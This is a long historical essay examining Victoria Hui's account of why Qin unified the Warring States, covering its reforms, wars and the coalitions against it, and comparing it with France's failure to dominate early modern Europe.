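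A soldier who brought back an enemy's head gained a rank and more land. Lander writes that each man had to earn his own rank, but according to Pines, the excavated laws show that a man could normally pass on part of it to one heir. Suppose a soldier rises to the third rank and dies at home. His heir receives the second or the first, and within another generation or two the family is back where it started. If he dies in battle, his heir receives the third rank in full. A family could keep its position only by continuing to serve, and a soldier who expected to be killed still had a reason to fight.

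Qin's penalties also supplied the state with labour. Qin often replaced mutilation with a large fine, which most people could pay only by working for the state. By Lander's figures, a man who would have lost his nose instead owed 10,000 coins and earned eight coins a day. Even if he spent none of his wages on food, he would need 1,250 days, nearly three and a half years, to clear the debt. For some crimes the state also confiscated a householder's wife, young children and property.

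### How far the records bear out the received picture

Han historians wrote the standard account of Qin, and scholars had often suspected them of exaggerating its power to make their own rulers look moderate. Lander concludes from the excavated documents that the system did exist, "at least in some areas". Qianling may not have been typical, because it was a frontier county and, as Wang argues, most of its people were outsiders whom the government had moved there. Officials may have watched such a county more closely than an old farming district in the Qin heartland, or had more trouble controlling it.

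The Liye files begin more than 130 years after Shang Yang's first reforms, so they cannot show how much of the system he built. The *Shiji* dates the first order for men to register their ages to 231 BCE, only ten years before unification. Qin was still improving its registers as it began its last conquests, and historians should not assume that the same administrative system already supported its armies in the 340s.

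Qin's administration did not always run as the laws intended. Tong (2023), in *Appendices for State Power and Governance in Early Imperial China*, lists the overseers of Qianling's granary by date. Of the first eight entries, covering roughly 221 to 218 BCE, five name an acting overseer. Staack (2023) compares Liye documents with the official rules for writing them, and asks which rules the county's clerks followed and which they deliberately neglected.

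Hui writes that Qin completely removed the nobility from its administration. Pines is a little more cautious, arguing that the ranks broke the aristocracy's monopoly on power and either abolished it as a class or greatly weakened it. He cites a marked change in how Qin's elite buried their dead. The Qin documents found so far contain no sign of independent elites, but the administrators who wrote them might have had little reason to mention people whose standing did not come from the state.

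The evidence is weakest on taxation. Hui says that Qin taxed almost everything a household produced above subsistence, and cites one modern account that puts the share at nearly two thirds. In the same note she warns that nobody has systematically studied the total burden on free peasants. Any such figure has to combine a land tax, a head tax, military service and labour, which means converting days of work into grain. Even the land tax is uncertain. Archaeology's *Flexible Tax Brackets* (2021) reports that the historian Yang Zhenhong examined nearly a hundred Qin and Han slips and found a more sophisticated system than the fixed amount of crops historians had long assumed. The estimate of two thirds could be roughly right, but it is too uncertain to support a comparison between Qin and other states.

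### Completeness and the advantage of backwardness

Little in Qin's programme was new. According to the *Shiji*, an earlier duke of Qin registered the population in groups of five in 375 BCE, nineteen years before Shang Yang's first reforms. The *Guanzi*, a collection of writings associated with Qi, describes officials inspecting households every autumn, counting their members and comparing the quality of their land. Hui traces Qin's reforms to the "rich country and strong army" programmes of earlier powers, especially Wei, where Shang Yang had looked for work. Pines likewise regards the push towards farming and mass armies as common to the competing states.

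Hui therefore attributes Qin's advantage to how fully it applied these ideas and how firmly it built them into its institutions. This is plausible because the measures depended heavily on one another.

But the surviving evidence makes it hard to show that Qin went further than its rivals. Lander notes that all the competing states carried out such reforms, but only Qin's are well recorded. Archaeologists have no county archive from Zhao or Qi comparable to the one from Liye. Historians can therefore be fairly confident that Qin's reforms were thorough by the third century BCE, but less confident that the other states' reforms were not. Inferring from Qin's victories that its reforms went further would repeat the circular reasoning that Castro complained of.

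Hui also argues that Qin gained from starting late. She borrows the phrase "advantage of backwardness" from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who applied it to countries that industrialized late and could adopt methods others had already developed. Qin's rulers could similarly choose among reforms and stratagems that other states had practised for generations. Qin's weakness also gave its rivals less reason to combine against it. It had lost important territory west of the Yellow River to Wei between 419 and 385 BCE, so its claim that it only wanted to recover its place among the great powers was fairly believable.

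Hui does not mention a possible third benefit. Qin's economy was less commercial than those of the eastern states, and Pines notes that it issued coins only from about 337 BCE, centuries after some of them did. A government that meant to squeeze merchants would presumably have met less resistance where there were fewer of them.

Backwardness alone cannot explain Qin's rise, however, because Yan was also weak for most of the period and never came close to conquering the others. A weak state had to survive long enough to use the reforms it borrowed, and its rulers had to keep to them when powerful people objected. Qin had a fertile, easily defended home basin, and it continued the reforms even after executing Shang Yang, who had introduced them.

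## How Qin defeated the alliances against it

For more than three centuries after 656 BCE, other states checked every power that tried to dominate the Chinese system, including Chu, Qi, Jin and Wu in turn. Hui suggests that Qin acted as a "balancer" in these years, because Jin and Chu both wanted it as an ally, and it helped Chu drive out Wu's army after the Chu capital fell in 506.

Wei was the next to try. By 356 its ruler, King Hui, had forced Han, Zhao and several smaller states into a league under his direction, according to *The Warring States Period (453-221)* (Eno, 2010). When Wei attacked Zhao in 354 and Han in 344, Qi intervened and defeated Wei both times. By 340 Wei was so weak that its enemy Chu rescued it, because Qi would have gained too much by destroying it. The other states had combined against Wei and then saved it from Qi, much as Waltz would have predicted.

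*The Dynamics of International Politics in Ancient China* (2005), the second chapter of Hui's book, describes balancing as prevailing until about 300 BCE. Qin had begun its reforms more than fifty years earlier, so for two generations balancing seemed to work while Qin, which would later overcome it, was growing stronger.

### Hui's count of the wars

Hui counted the wars that involved at least one great power before and after 356 BCE, when the reforms began. In the 300 years before that date, Qin started 11 of 161 wars, or about one every 27 years. In the next 136 years it started 51 of 95, or about one every two years and eight months.

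Qin won 47 of those 51 wars. Its rivals responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin but did not stop its rise. The six rivals attacked one another far more often than they allied against Qin, doing so in 27 of the 95 wars.

Qin's 92 percent success rate partly reflects its timing, since it often invaded states that were already fighting someone else. When others attacked Qin, it won only three of five wars. Five wars are too few for a firm comparison, but the difference fits Hui's view that Qin won by choosing its wars carefully as well as by being strong.

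The figures are more exact than the sources justify. Riegel (2023), in *A Journal of My Misgivings*, examines the work of Liang Yusheng, an eighteenth-century scholar who compared the *Shiji*'s accounts of the same events. Liang found mistakes in the dates, locations, scale and casualties of battles, and sometimes in their outcomes. Most of the mistakes concern Qin's wars with Jin and its three successor states, because Sima Qian wrote most about those wars.

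Hui's main results would hold even if the record of wars contained many errors. If half the wars among Qin's rivals were missing, adding those 27 would bring the total to 122 and lower the share that Qin started from 54 to 42 percent. If ten of Qin's 47 victories were really draws or defeats, it would still have won 73 percent of the wars it started.

The comparison between the two periods is less secure, because the evidence for them comes from different texts. The *Zuozhuan*, which is attached to a chronicle of the eastern state of Lu, covers much of the first period. The evidence for the second comes from the *Shiji*, which, as Pines notes, drew on Qin records that are now lost. An eastern chronicler may have missed some of Qin's early wars, while Qin's scribes had good reason to record the later ones. Qin clearly became more aggressive, since it conquered all the other states, but perhaps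 not by as much as the jump from 7 to 54 percent suggests.

The change may also have been less sudden than Hui's dividing line suggests. Sima Qian dated Qin's rise to the reign of Duke Xian (384–362 BCE), who died before Shang Yang reached Qin, so some of the recovery may have come before the reforms that Hui credits for it.

### The coalitions against Qin

In the 330s and 320s BCE, advocates of *hezong* began urging the weaker states to unite. Qi Haixia (2023), in *Balancing in Ancient China*, lists eight coalitions that followed and judges four of them successful, one more than Hui does. She counts a coalition as successful if it pushed Qin back, though none of them did Qin lasting harm.

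| Date (BCE) | Members | Major states that stayed out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | Wei, Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | Qi | Failure |
| 298–296 | Qi, Han, Wei | Zhao, Chu, Yan | Success |
| 294–286 | Han, Wei | Qi, Zhao, Chu, Yan | Failure |
| 287 | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Chu | Success |
| 274 | Qi, Wei | Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | Failure |
| 259–257 | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Han, Yan, Qi | Success |
| 247 | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | Qi | Success |
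| 241 | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | Qi | Failure |

Qi and Chu were the two strongest of the six rivals for much of this time, yet they never appear in the same coalition. They came closest in 318. By Eno's account, Qi helped launch a campaign against Qin that year, but the kings of Qi and Chu could not agree on who should command it. When the other allies chose Chu, Qi withdrew its active support. Qi Haixia adds that Chu and Yan sent no troops. If both accounts are right, the allies attacked the Hangu Pass, the fortified eastern entrance to Qin, without an army from Qi or Chu. The attack failed, and Qin took land from Han.

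Qi Haixia thinks the rivals resisted Qin less fiercely than they had resisted Wei and Qi because Qin followed the norms of the time on taking territory until it was too strong to stop. In her account, those norms allowed a state to absorb medium-sized neighbours and to demand cities from large ones, but not to annex a great power outright. Wei and Qi provoked crushing responses when they broke this rule.

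Her own cases support this only weakly. Besides the eight coalitions against Qin, she lists two campaigns against Wei and one against Qi, and she records whether the target of each had violently annexed a large state. Four of the five efforts against targets that had done so succeeded, compared with three of the six against targets that had not. If annexation made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. She also codes Qin as not having annexed a large state for the coalitions of 247 and 241, although it had taken half of Chu by then.

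Qin's restraint may still have mattered because it gave the other states no obvious moment to act. Hui describes Qin's method as piecemeal encroachment. It seized nearby land, used it to store supplies and protect its flanks, and then advanced from there, which also eased the problem of distance. The loss of a few border cities hurt Wei but hardly seemed worth a war to Yan or Qi. Qin also expanded where few of its rivals were paying attention. Late in the fourth century it moved into what is now Sichuan, a fertile and thinly populated region from which it could threaten Chu along the Yangtze.

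### From Wei's captured commander to the ruin of Qi

In 341 BCE Qin invaded Wei just after Qi had defeated Wei. Qin's commander doubted that he could win an open battle, so he invited Wei's commander to his camp to negotiate peace, took him prisoner, and then seized territory with little fighting. Hui dates the reversal of power between Qin and Wei to this episode. The timing probably mattered more than the trick, because Wei had already lost two wars to Qi and Qin was taking advantage of those defeats.

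By 312 Qi and Chu had allied, and each was stronger than Qin. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory if it would break with Qi. Chu agreed, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. The furious king of Chu launched two badly planned attacks, and Qi did not intervene. Both attacks failed, and Chu lost two cities and 600 *li* of its own land.

Historians disagree about whether the text promises 600 square *li* of land (about 144 square kilometres) or a square with sides of 600 *li* (about 86,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Austria). A *li* is about half a kilometre. Chu's king would have been foolish to give up his best ally for the smaller area and naive to believe an offer of the larger one. Because he looks like a fool either way, the story was probably embellished. Qin's defeat of Chu that year, while Qi stayed out of the war, is better established than the bargain that supposedly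 led to it.

Qin repeated the approach a few years later. When a crisis in Qin's royal house encouraged its enemies to revive their alliance, Qin offered to return land it had taken from Chu, and Chu accepted. Qi saw no point in going on alone, and in 302 the three powers agreed to a balance among themselves. It collapsed soon after, when a Chu prince living as a hostage in Qin killed a Qin nobleman and fled.

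Qi then led Han and Wei to victory over Qin in 298–296. But in 293 Han and Wei fought Qin without Qi, lost their best troops, and were no longer great powers.

By 288 Qin had caught up with Qi, and people called their rulers the lords of west and east. In 287 Qi led Han, Zhao, Wei and Yan against Qin. In 284 the same four states joined Qin in an attack on Qi. Yan had the strongest motive. A generation earlier, Qi had used a disputed succession in Yan as an excuse to invade, and had kept troops there after installing a new king. That king spent decades preparing his revenge. Other states resented Qi's arrogance, and Qi had just annexed Song. The allies routed Qi's army, and Yan sacked Qi's capital. Yan ruled most of Qi until 279, when Qi's heir recovered it, but Qi never regained its strength.

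The states had balanced in the ordinary sense, combining against a powerful and aggressive neighbour and breaking its power. But that neighbour was the only state that could still match Qin. Qin had helped them and benefited greatly from the defeat.

Hui argues that rulers could not see Qin as the main danger until then, because several states were expanding at once. This slightly understates what they knew. Eno thinks rulers recognized Qin as an unprecedented menace by the end of the fourth century, and several coalitions had fought it by 284. Hui is more convincing on what they could do about it. Yan could not safely treat distant Qin as its chief enemy when neighboring Qi had recently occupied its capital.

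### Zhao stands aside and then fights alone

After 284 only Zhao still had an army fit to face Qin. Zhao had shown it could reform by creating an independent cavalry force in 307, but it had used its new strength to conquer Zhongshan and expand northwards.

In 279 Qin was preparing a large invasion of Chu and asked Zhao for peace so that nobody would attack it from behind. Zhao agreed, and Qin took the western half of Chu. This was *lianheng* in its simplest form, since Qin needed Zhao only to stay out of the war. Zhao gained some years of peace by letting Qin weaken a state that might have become Zhao's ally.

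Qin attacked Zhao in 262, and Zhao held it off for two years. According to the traditional account, Qin then bribed high officials at Zhao's court to have the state's capable commander dismissed. Zhao suffered a disastrous defeat at Changping in 260.

Qin went on to besiege Zhao's capital, Handan. The king of Wei sent an army to relieve the city, but a Qin envoy warned that Qin would next attack any state that helped, and the frightened king ordered his general to halt at the border. The threat made the collective-action problem worse, because the first state to help would now be Qin's next target. The king's half-brother, Lord Xinling, is supposed to have used a stolen half of a royal tally to claim command, and to have had the general killed when he hesitated. He then led 80,000 picked men to Handan, and Qin withdrew in 257. Eno cautions that the biographies that tell this story contain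 a good deal of fiction. Qi Haixia also lists Chu among Zhao's rescuers, so Lord Xinling probably did not save the city alone.

Despite that defeat, Qin now held about half the territory in the system. Zhao's survival did not lead its neighbours to protect it, and in 251 Yan attacked it to take land.

Han Fei, a philosopher who lived through the last decades of the period, thought both kinds of alliance harmed the states that joined them. States that sided with Qin lost their land to it piece by piece, and states that joined *hezong* wore out their armies trying to rescue allies they could not save. Once rulers believed this, they had little reason to ally against Qin, even if they wanted to survive. Each could reasonably expect the alliance to fail, and that expectation made failure more likely.

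### The last successful alliance

In 247 an alliance of five states commanded by Lord Xinling defeated Qin again and pushed its forces back to the Yellow River. Hui notes that this was the only alliance against Qin with a unified command. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that Lord Xinling wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

Whether or not Qin spread the rumour, the king was ready to believe it. In Eno's retelling, he had distrusted his half-brother, Lord Xinling, for years, ever since learning that Xinling had better informants in Zhao than he did. Xinling had also once taken over a royal army without permission. A man with enough authority to lead a coalition was dangerous to his own king, and Qin could exploit that existing danger.

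Lord Xinling died in 243, and in 241 the same five states tried again without him and failed. The change in command may explain the different result, but two campaigns six years apart are too few to establish this, especially since Qin was growing throughout that time.

In the traditional history, Qin uses bribery to remove a good enemy general three times: in Zhao before Changping, in Wei in 247, and in Zhao again shortly before Zhao fell. Qin may have found a method that worked, but betrayal is also an attractive explanation for a defeat, because the losers can blame a corrupt courtier instead of their army. Liang Yusheng thought that later masters of rhetoric had invented the strategists' speeches that Sima Qian took from texts now in the *Zhanguo ce*. Tong (2021), in *Framing the Qin collapse*, argues that Sima Qian or his father edited their sources to give the empire's fall a consistent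 story. They could have edited the sources on its rise in the same way.

Hui's explanation would be weaker without these episodes, but it would still have some support, because the lists of who fought whom show that Qin's enemies were divided even if the speeches are set aside. Historians cannot determine how much of that division Qin caused and how much already existed.

### Why the others did not copy Qin in time

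All six rivals had tried some of the same reforms while Qin was still rising. Eno judges that the changes went furthest in Qin and probably least far in Chu, where hereditary families kept more of their power. But by 284, Qin had beaten or outlasted most of the states that might have taken reform further. Han and Wei were so demoralized that they gave up territory without fighting. Besides taking land, Qin killed soldiers in large numbers, which made recovery harder because a state that regained its cities and their tax revenue would still lack those men.

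Qin's rivals also had little time to catch up by copying its reforms. By Hui's dates, Qin took 68 years to equal Qi, from its first reforms in 356 to 288. A rival that began the same programme in 284 and progressed at the same speed would have caught up in 216, five years after Qin conquered the last of them. This comparison is rough, because a late starter might learn faster, as Qin had. But it would also have been reforming under attack, and Qin was by then far stronger than Qi had been.

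Weakness alone does not account for Qi's failure to prepare. Qi was the farthest from Qin and the last state to fall, so it had nearly sixty years to rebuild after recovering its independence in 279. It seems to have spent them avoiding trouble. Eno calls its policy appeasement, and Hui calls it isolationism. Qi Haixia traces the policy to the attack of 284, which would have given Qi little affection for the neighbours it was supposed to save.

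### The conquests and the new counties

In 236 Qin stopped taking territory piece by piece and set out to destroy the other states entirely. Its strategist Li Si advised the king that these states already obeyed Qin like provinces, but that if he moved slowly they might recover and form another *hezong* alliance. Qin sent bribes ahead of its armies to prevent any last-minute coalition, and kept the distant states quiet while it attacked the near ones. Han fell first, in 230. Qi, the most distant, surrendered in 221, when no other state was left to help it.

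The remaining states resisted hard. Hui describes states mobilizing their whole populations, including women and teenagers. Zhao beat Qin's armies twice in the late 230s, and Chu destroyed the first army Qin sent to conquer it. But each state was now fighting alone, and Qin could replace a lost army and attack again. Earlier encroachment had also reduced Chu and Zhao to about half their former size, so Qin had less left to conquer.

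Governing a conquered country is harder than taking its capital, and Hui thinks this difficulty is often the last real check on a would-be empire. Qin overcame it partly because its rivals' reforms had created working administrations that it could take over. Qin turned the defeated kingdoms into commanderies and counties under appointed administrators. The files from Qianling, which include registers and records of vacant posts, come from one such county.

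After unification, some of Qin's ministers argued that Yan, Qi and Chu were too far away to govern directly and that the emperor should give them to his sons. In his reply, translated in *The Chín Interlude*, Li Si pointed out that the Zhou kings had done the same for their relatives, whose descendants ended up invading one another's lands. He wanted administrative districts everywhere, with rewards paid from revenue instead of in land. The emperor agreed, so no new set of rulers inherited the old kingdoms.

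### Whether Qin was bound to win

Within a century or so of Qin's victory, Han writers were arguing about why it had won. The statesman Jia Yi gave weight to Qin's favourable geography. Sima Qian doubted that mountains were enough to explain the victory and credited Heaven. Both wrote after Qin had won, and hindsight can easily make every battle after 356 BC look like a step toward that outcome.

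Hui, however, thinks the outcome may have stayed open until 247, when an alliance could still beat Qin even though Qin held half the system. In her view, unification became more or less inevitable only after that alliance broke up. She is surely right that the outcome was open for a long time. In 287 Qin faced Qi and four other states together, and Qin would have been in a far worse position if those four had not changed sides.

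Her case for 247 is weaker. The allies drove Qin back to the Yellow River, but they did not break its army or enter its home territory, and Qin had recovered from similar defeats in 296 and 257. To save themselves, the five states would have had to stay allied for years, under a general whose own king feared him and with Qi still refusing to join. That was possible but unlikely by then. The better chance had probably passed in 284, when a coalition strong enough to ruin a great power attacked Qi rather than Qin.

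## The comparison with early modern Europe

Qin conquered six other states, but a single case is not enough to establish which of its advantages decided the outcome. Hui compares Warring States China with Europe between 1495 and 1815 to help determine this.

Hui compares ancient China with early modern Europe using "paired comparisons of uncommon cases", a method that Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly proposed in 2001. Researchers usually want the cases they compare to be alike in everything except the factor under study, but these two lay at opposite ends of Eurasia and about two thousand years apart. With this method, they look for the same causes at work in two very different settings, then examine how local conditions combined with those causes to produce different results.

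Each system also serves as a counterfactual for the other. Judging from Europe alone, we would expect the Chinese states to go on checking each leading power, as they did for more than three centuries. Chinese history would instead lead us to expect a European ruler to reform his state, divide his enemies and absorb them, and to ask why none managed it. Hui takes this two-way approach from the historian Bin Wong, who objected to treating Europe as the norm and asking what went wrong in China. It is an improvement because a scholar who asked only why balancing failed in China would have no reason to look for weaknesses in Europe's would-be conquerors.

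The two cases are not completely independent. In the seventeenth century, European reformers read Jesuit accounts of Chinese administration, and Hui cites the historian Herrlee Creel's view that China inspired Berlin's first written civil service examination, in 1693. This hardly weakens the comparison, because by then France and the Habsburgs had been fighting each other for two centuries without such examinations.

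### Contractors, lenders and indecisive wars

France and the Habsburgs were the first powers to seek dominance in Europe after 1495. Under Charles V, the Habsburg dynasty ruled Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and much of Italy. Both sides relied on self-weakening expedients such as hiring mercenaries, borrowing and selling offices. Mercenary contractors billed rulers monthly, and taxes came in too slowly to cover the bills, so rulers borrowed. Lenders often demanded the right to collect future taxes themselves, sometimes for years ahead. That left rulers with less income for the next campaign, so they borrowed again or sold more offices.

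These debts led unpaid troops to mutiny and some contractors to surrender to the enemy. According to Hui, the great powers could usually beat weaker neighbours but could rarely hold what they took or raise enough from it to pay for another war. She calls the result a balance of relative weaknesses and quotes the historian Paul Kennedy, who compared the two rivals to "punch-drunk boxers" clinging to each other.

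Hui thinks Europe might have developed more like China if France had continued the reforms that Charles VII made in 1445. Charles, who became king in 1422 when the English claimed his throne, set up twenty companies of heavy cavalry, the first standing army in Europe, and sharply raised taxes. But he kept mercenaries in the infantry and went on selling offices. When his successors invaded Italy in 1494, they expanded these quicker methods instead of building up the royal administration. Later kings could not easily turn back, because they would have had to compensate the office-holders and repay the lenders.

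Her description of these wars as indecisive needs some qualification. *War Did Make States* matches historical borders with records of conflict from 1490 to 1790 and finds that war was crucial to the territorial expansion of European states well before the French Revolution. Hui allows for some of this, since she says survival was rarely at stake except for small political units. Her argument requires only that the great powers could not absorb one another.

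In addition to the Habsburgs' money problems, the Reformation turned many of Charles V's German princes against him. He eventually abdicated and divided his lands between his brother and his son. A better tax system would have helped him fight the Protestant princes, but it would not have removed their reasons for resisting.

### Prussia, Russia and revolutionary France

Foreign armies overran Brandenburg, the core of the later Prussian state, during the Thirty Years' War (1618–48). Its rulers then began building their own administration. They had fewer sold offices and old debts to clear away than France did, something like the advantage of backwardness that Hui sees in Qin. A century later Prussia prevailed over Austria. Russia also reformed and defeated Sweden in 1709, while Austria made some half-hearted changes. The three then divided Poland among themselves. Larger conquests thus became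 possible as governments grew stronger.

In *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, Bosshart and Weigand (2025) give more direct evidence that war could strengthen a European state, even in the seventeenth century. They use planned troop movements recorded in secret military communications to estimate how exposure to the Thirty Years' War affected individual towns. During the war, rulers gained power as they tried to prevent plunder and organize supplies. Afterwards, they used that power to consolidate autocratic rule through propaganda and repression.

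The French Revolution abolished the sale of public offices. Revolutionary governments ruled the provinces directly, nationalized taxation and introduced universal conscription, which gave France larger, cheaper and more effective armies. Promotion by merit helped Napoleon rise. He was good at isolating his enemies diplomatically, and several times he had most of Europe on his side against a single opponent.

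Hui judges that by 1810 Napoleonic France was on the verge of uniting Europe in one empire, as Qin had united China. Napoleon had come closer to this than any earlier European ruler, but Hui's judgement is probably too strong. Britain controlled the sea that year, Russia was still independent, and the war in Spain was tying down a large French army.

### Why Napoleon failed where Qin succeeded

Hui (2005) argues in *Rethinking the Dynamics of International Politics in Early Modern Europe* that Europe's would-be conquerors failed because they "did not follow the logic of domination fully". She gives six reasons for Napoleon's failure.

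| | Qin | Napoleonic France |
|---|---|---|
| Available methods | Could copy reforms and stratagems that others had practised for centuries | Had to invent most of its methods |
| Appearance to rivals | Took familiar reforms further, so it did not look very dangerous for decades | Its revolutionary changes alarmed everyone |
| Conquered states | Had working administrations that it could take over | Had weaker administrations, so they were harder to absorb |
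| Men and money | Came from its own population | Came partly from allies, who could desert |
| Defeated armies | Killed soldiers in large numbers to slow recovery | Spared potential allies, who later rebuilt their forces |
| Strongest financial rival | Faced no state with a system of public credit | Faced Britain, which could pay its allies to change sides |

One success and one failure are too few cases to show how much each difference mattered. Any one of the six, or any combination of them, could have been enough. The differences also overlap, since the last three all depend partly on Napoleon's need for allies.

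Some of these arguments are more convincing than others. The first conflicts with Hui's later work, which says that revolutionary France copied a model England, the Dutch, Sweden and Prussia had already developed. On the second, critics such as Schroeder say the balancing against Napoleon was weak. Hui replies that Britain, at least, was determined to stop him, so the balancing was still stronger than any Qin faced. The third fits Spain better than the lands next to France. French prefects governed Belgium, the Rhineland and Piedmont for a decade or more, which suggests that weak local administration was not always an obstacle.

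The fourth reason, Napoleon's dependence on allies, has the best evidence. Hui compares two armies, each reported to number 600,000. Allies supplied about half of the army Napoleon mobilized against Russia in 1812, while the king of Qin raised his entire army for the war against Chu in 226–223 BCE from Qin's own population. France had about 25 million people, perhaps 5 million more than all the Warring States together.

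The Chinese figure is doubtful, like most army sizes from the period. If Qin ruled two thirds of those 20 million people by 226, an army of 600,000 would be 4.5 percent of its population. The 300,000 men France supplied in 1812 were 1.2 percent of its population, but France also had roughly 200,000 soldiers in Spain, which brings its share to 2 percent. If the Qin army was half its reported size, its share would be about 2.3 percent, almost the same as France's.

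Some of the soldiers Qin raised from its "own population" may have been foreigners a few years earlier, because Qin had conquered Han and Zhao just before this campaign and may have conscripted men there. They would still have served under Qin's officials, while Napoleon's allied troops belonged to other rulers, and this contrast holds whatever the size of either army. Prussia and Austria both sent troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812, and both were at war with him by August 1813.

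The fifth reason is harder to assess. Hui points out that Spanish soldiers whom the French had disbanded became guerrillas, and that Prussia, Russia and Austria quickly rebuilt their armies after turning against France. Massacring prisoners would have left fewer men to fight again, but it might also have persuaded other armies not to surrender.

### British public credit

Britain also borrowed heavily to fight France, but Hui counts the system of public credit it developed around 1700 as self-strengthening. The difference was who collected the taxes. When a French king borrowed, he often gave his lenders control of a future tax, so his administration shrank as his debts grew. In Britain, the state's own salaried officers collected the taxes that backed its debt, and the state paid bondholders interest from the proceeds. Parliament approved these taxes, which made repayment more credible.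 To borrow more, the government had to collect more tax, so its administration grew along with its debt.

O'Brien reports in *The Myth of Anglophone Succession* that real British spending on the army and navy rose fifteenfold between 1688 and 1815, much faster than the economy grew. He thinks Britain's continental rivals could not raise enough through taxes and borrowing to match it. But he credits Britain's fertile land, cheap energy and skilled workforce as well as its financial institutions.

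Hui has a good defence against the charge that she judged British credit by its success, because a historian could have asked in 1790 who collected the taxes, long before anyone knew who would win. However, Britain also hired German troops, let army officers buy their commissions and paid other states to fight. Hui counts Napoleon's reliance on allies as a weakness but treats Britain's ability to buy them as a strength.

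France and Britain had different aims. Napoleon needed allies to help him conquer and hold territory, so their desertion could destroy his empire. Britain only had to stop him, and could look for another ally if one made peace. Relying on allies may therefore suit a defender but ruin a conqueror, and a single list of strengthening and weakening measures cannot show this difference.

### Whether the labels depend on the results

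Dingxin Zhao (赵鼎新, 2006), then a sociologist at the University of Chicago, reviewed Hui's book for the Chinese journal *Sociological Studies* (社会学研究). In the review, *在西方比较历史方法的阴影下* ("In the Shadow of the Western Comparative-Historical Method"), he questions the whole division into strengthening and weakening measures.

Zhao argues that European states on the "self-weakening" path were not weak. Louis XIV centralized France, yet France repeatedly lost to Britain afterwards. The revolution of 1688 limited the British king but made his government more legitimate, so the government could often raise more money than France once the ruling elite agreed in parliament. War finance also gave governments a reason to encourage trade, which helped military production and technology. Other European states gradually moved towards the British model, and together they came to rule most of the world. Zhao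 adds that no such alternative could compete with Qin's kind of reform in the Warring States.

Hui also thinks that Britain became stronger, so the two scholars disagree mainly about what to call it. But if they can put the same country under opposite labels, the labels are not clear enough. The Dutch are a similar case, because Hui lists them among the states that strengthened themselves even though they relied heavily on foreign mercenaries and borrowed money.

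Zhao argues the reverse about China. In the Spring and Autumn period, before the Warring States, rulers generally granted conquered land to nobles and successful commanders. This strengthened the nobility and weakened the state, and Zhao blames the practice for the collapse of Jin and several other central states. Hui says that Chu, Qi and Jin were building up their administrations from the beginning.

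Both descriptions are partly right. Qi Haixia writes that some states set up counties and introduced new taxes and military levies during this period, while aristocratic government still limited how many men they could mobilize. She agrees with Zhao's criticism and says that Hui "seems to confuse cause and effect". But she describes Napoleonic France as Hui's example of reform from weakness, although Hui classes its reforms as self-strengthening.

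If Zhao is right about the early Chinese states, the two systems developed more similarly than Hui suggests. China's interstate wars had gone on for 300 years when Qin began its reforms in 356 BCE, and Europe's for 298 years when France ordered its first mass conscription in 1793. The close match is a coincidence, but on this timeline the main difference between the systems came afterward. Qin took 135 years to conquer its rivals, mostly a few cities at a time, whereas France tried to dominate Europe in about twenty.

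### Nobles, clergy and towns

Hui treats the expedients largely as choices that rulers made because they were easier in the short run. Zhao doubts that the rulers had much choice. He imagines Louis XIV reading Shang Yang and trying to carry out the same programme. Louis would have faced nobles, a powerful church and a strong middle class, whereas Qin's reformers faced only a nobility already in decline.

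Europe's towns were especially important. Many had become fully or partly independent early in the Middle Ages, before warfare intensified. Zhao argues that European kings were too weak to conscript standing armies, as the Warring States did, but that rich towns and developed financial markets let them hire soldiers instead. This worked well for a while, but it also made rulers dependent on people with money, who could demand something in return.

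Jørgen Møller, a political scientist at Aarhus University, made a related argument in "Why Europe Avoided Hegemony" (2014). According to Qi Haixia's summary, he compared the Habsburgs' failure with Qin's success and concluded that strong privileged groups restrained European governments, while the Warring States had no comparable middle class. Qi Haixia accepts that Europe and China had many domestic differences but sees no proof that these caused the different outcomes.

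Møller has since traced these restraints much further back. *The Claim*, the opening chapter of his book *Why Europe?*, describes a double balance in which European rulers had to contend with one another and with their own nobles, clergy and townsmen. Møller dates the turning point to the eleventh century, when church reformers challenged the power of kings and emperors to appoint bishops. *New Perspectives on State Formation* (2023), a review of recent books, reports that other scholars have also been paying more attention to the medieval Church.

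A cause that began in the eleventh century cannot easily explain why Prussia and Russia became so much stronger in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Bosshart and Weigand's evidence shows that the restraints could change, because exposure to the Thirty Years' War helped rulers dismantle their parliaments. French revolutionaries attacked the privileges of nobles, clergy and office-holders, and within twenty years France had conquered more of Europe than it had under any of its kings. This timing supports Møller, since conquest came after the restraints fell, but it supports Hui equally well.

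In the title of her reply on the *International Studies Quarterly* blog, *Moller confirms "War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe"* (2014), Hui presents Moller's work as support for her book. The two accounts do fit together, since privileged groups help to explain why rulers turned to contractors and lenders, and the cost of contractors and lenders helps to explain why the rulers' wars achieved so little. But the more privileged groups limited a king's options, the less sense it makes to explain Europe's outcome by his poor choice of strategy.

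### Weapons, loyalty and culture

Gilpin thought weapons had made conquest easier in China. Hui finds it hard to believe that swords, spears and crossbows favoured domination while modern artillery favoured defence. She dismisses this too quickly, because from the early sixteenth century European engineers built low, thick fortress walls with angled bastions to withstand cannon, and sieges could last for months. Defenders in Europe may well have had the advantage for long periods.

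Weapons explain the changes within Europe less well, however. The muskets and cannon of 1805 were better than those of 1750, but not by nearly enough to account for Napoleon's conquests. Mass conscription and a different way of choosing officers are more likely explanations.

Zhao puts more weight on nationalism and on Europe's larger and more varied terrain. Before modern nationalism, he argues, ordinary people cared little who ruled them, and educated men served whichever state would employ them, as Shang Yang did. Once Qin had defeated a ruling house, its subjects had little reason to keep fighting. Zhao thinks the wars of the Warring States were in this respect closer to civil wars than to international ones. Napoleon, by contrast, invaded Spain in a nationalist age and faced a guerrilla war his armies could not win.

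Nationalism probably did make Napoleon's task harder, and it explains the Spanish guerrillas better than his failure to kill enough soldiers does. But people in the Warring States also cared about their own kingdoms. Qi recovered its independence after five years under Yan, and rebels revived several of the conquered kingdoms within months of rising against the Qin dynasty in 209 BCE.

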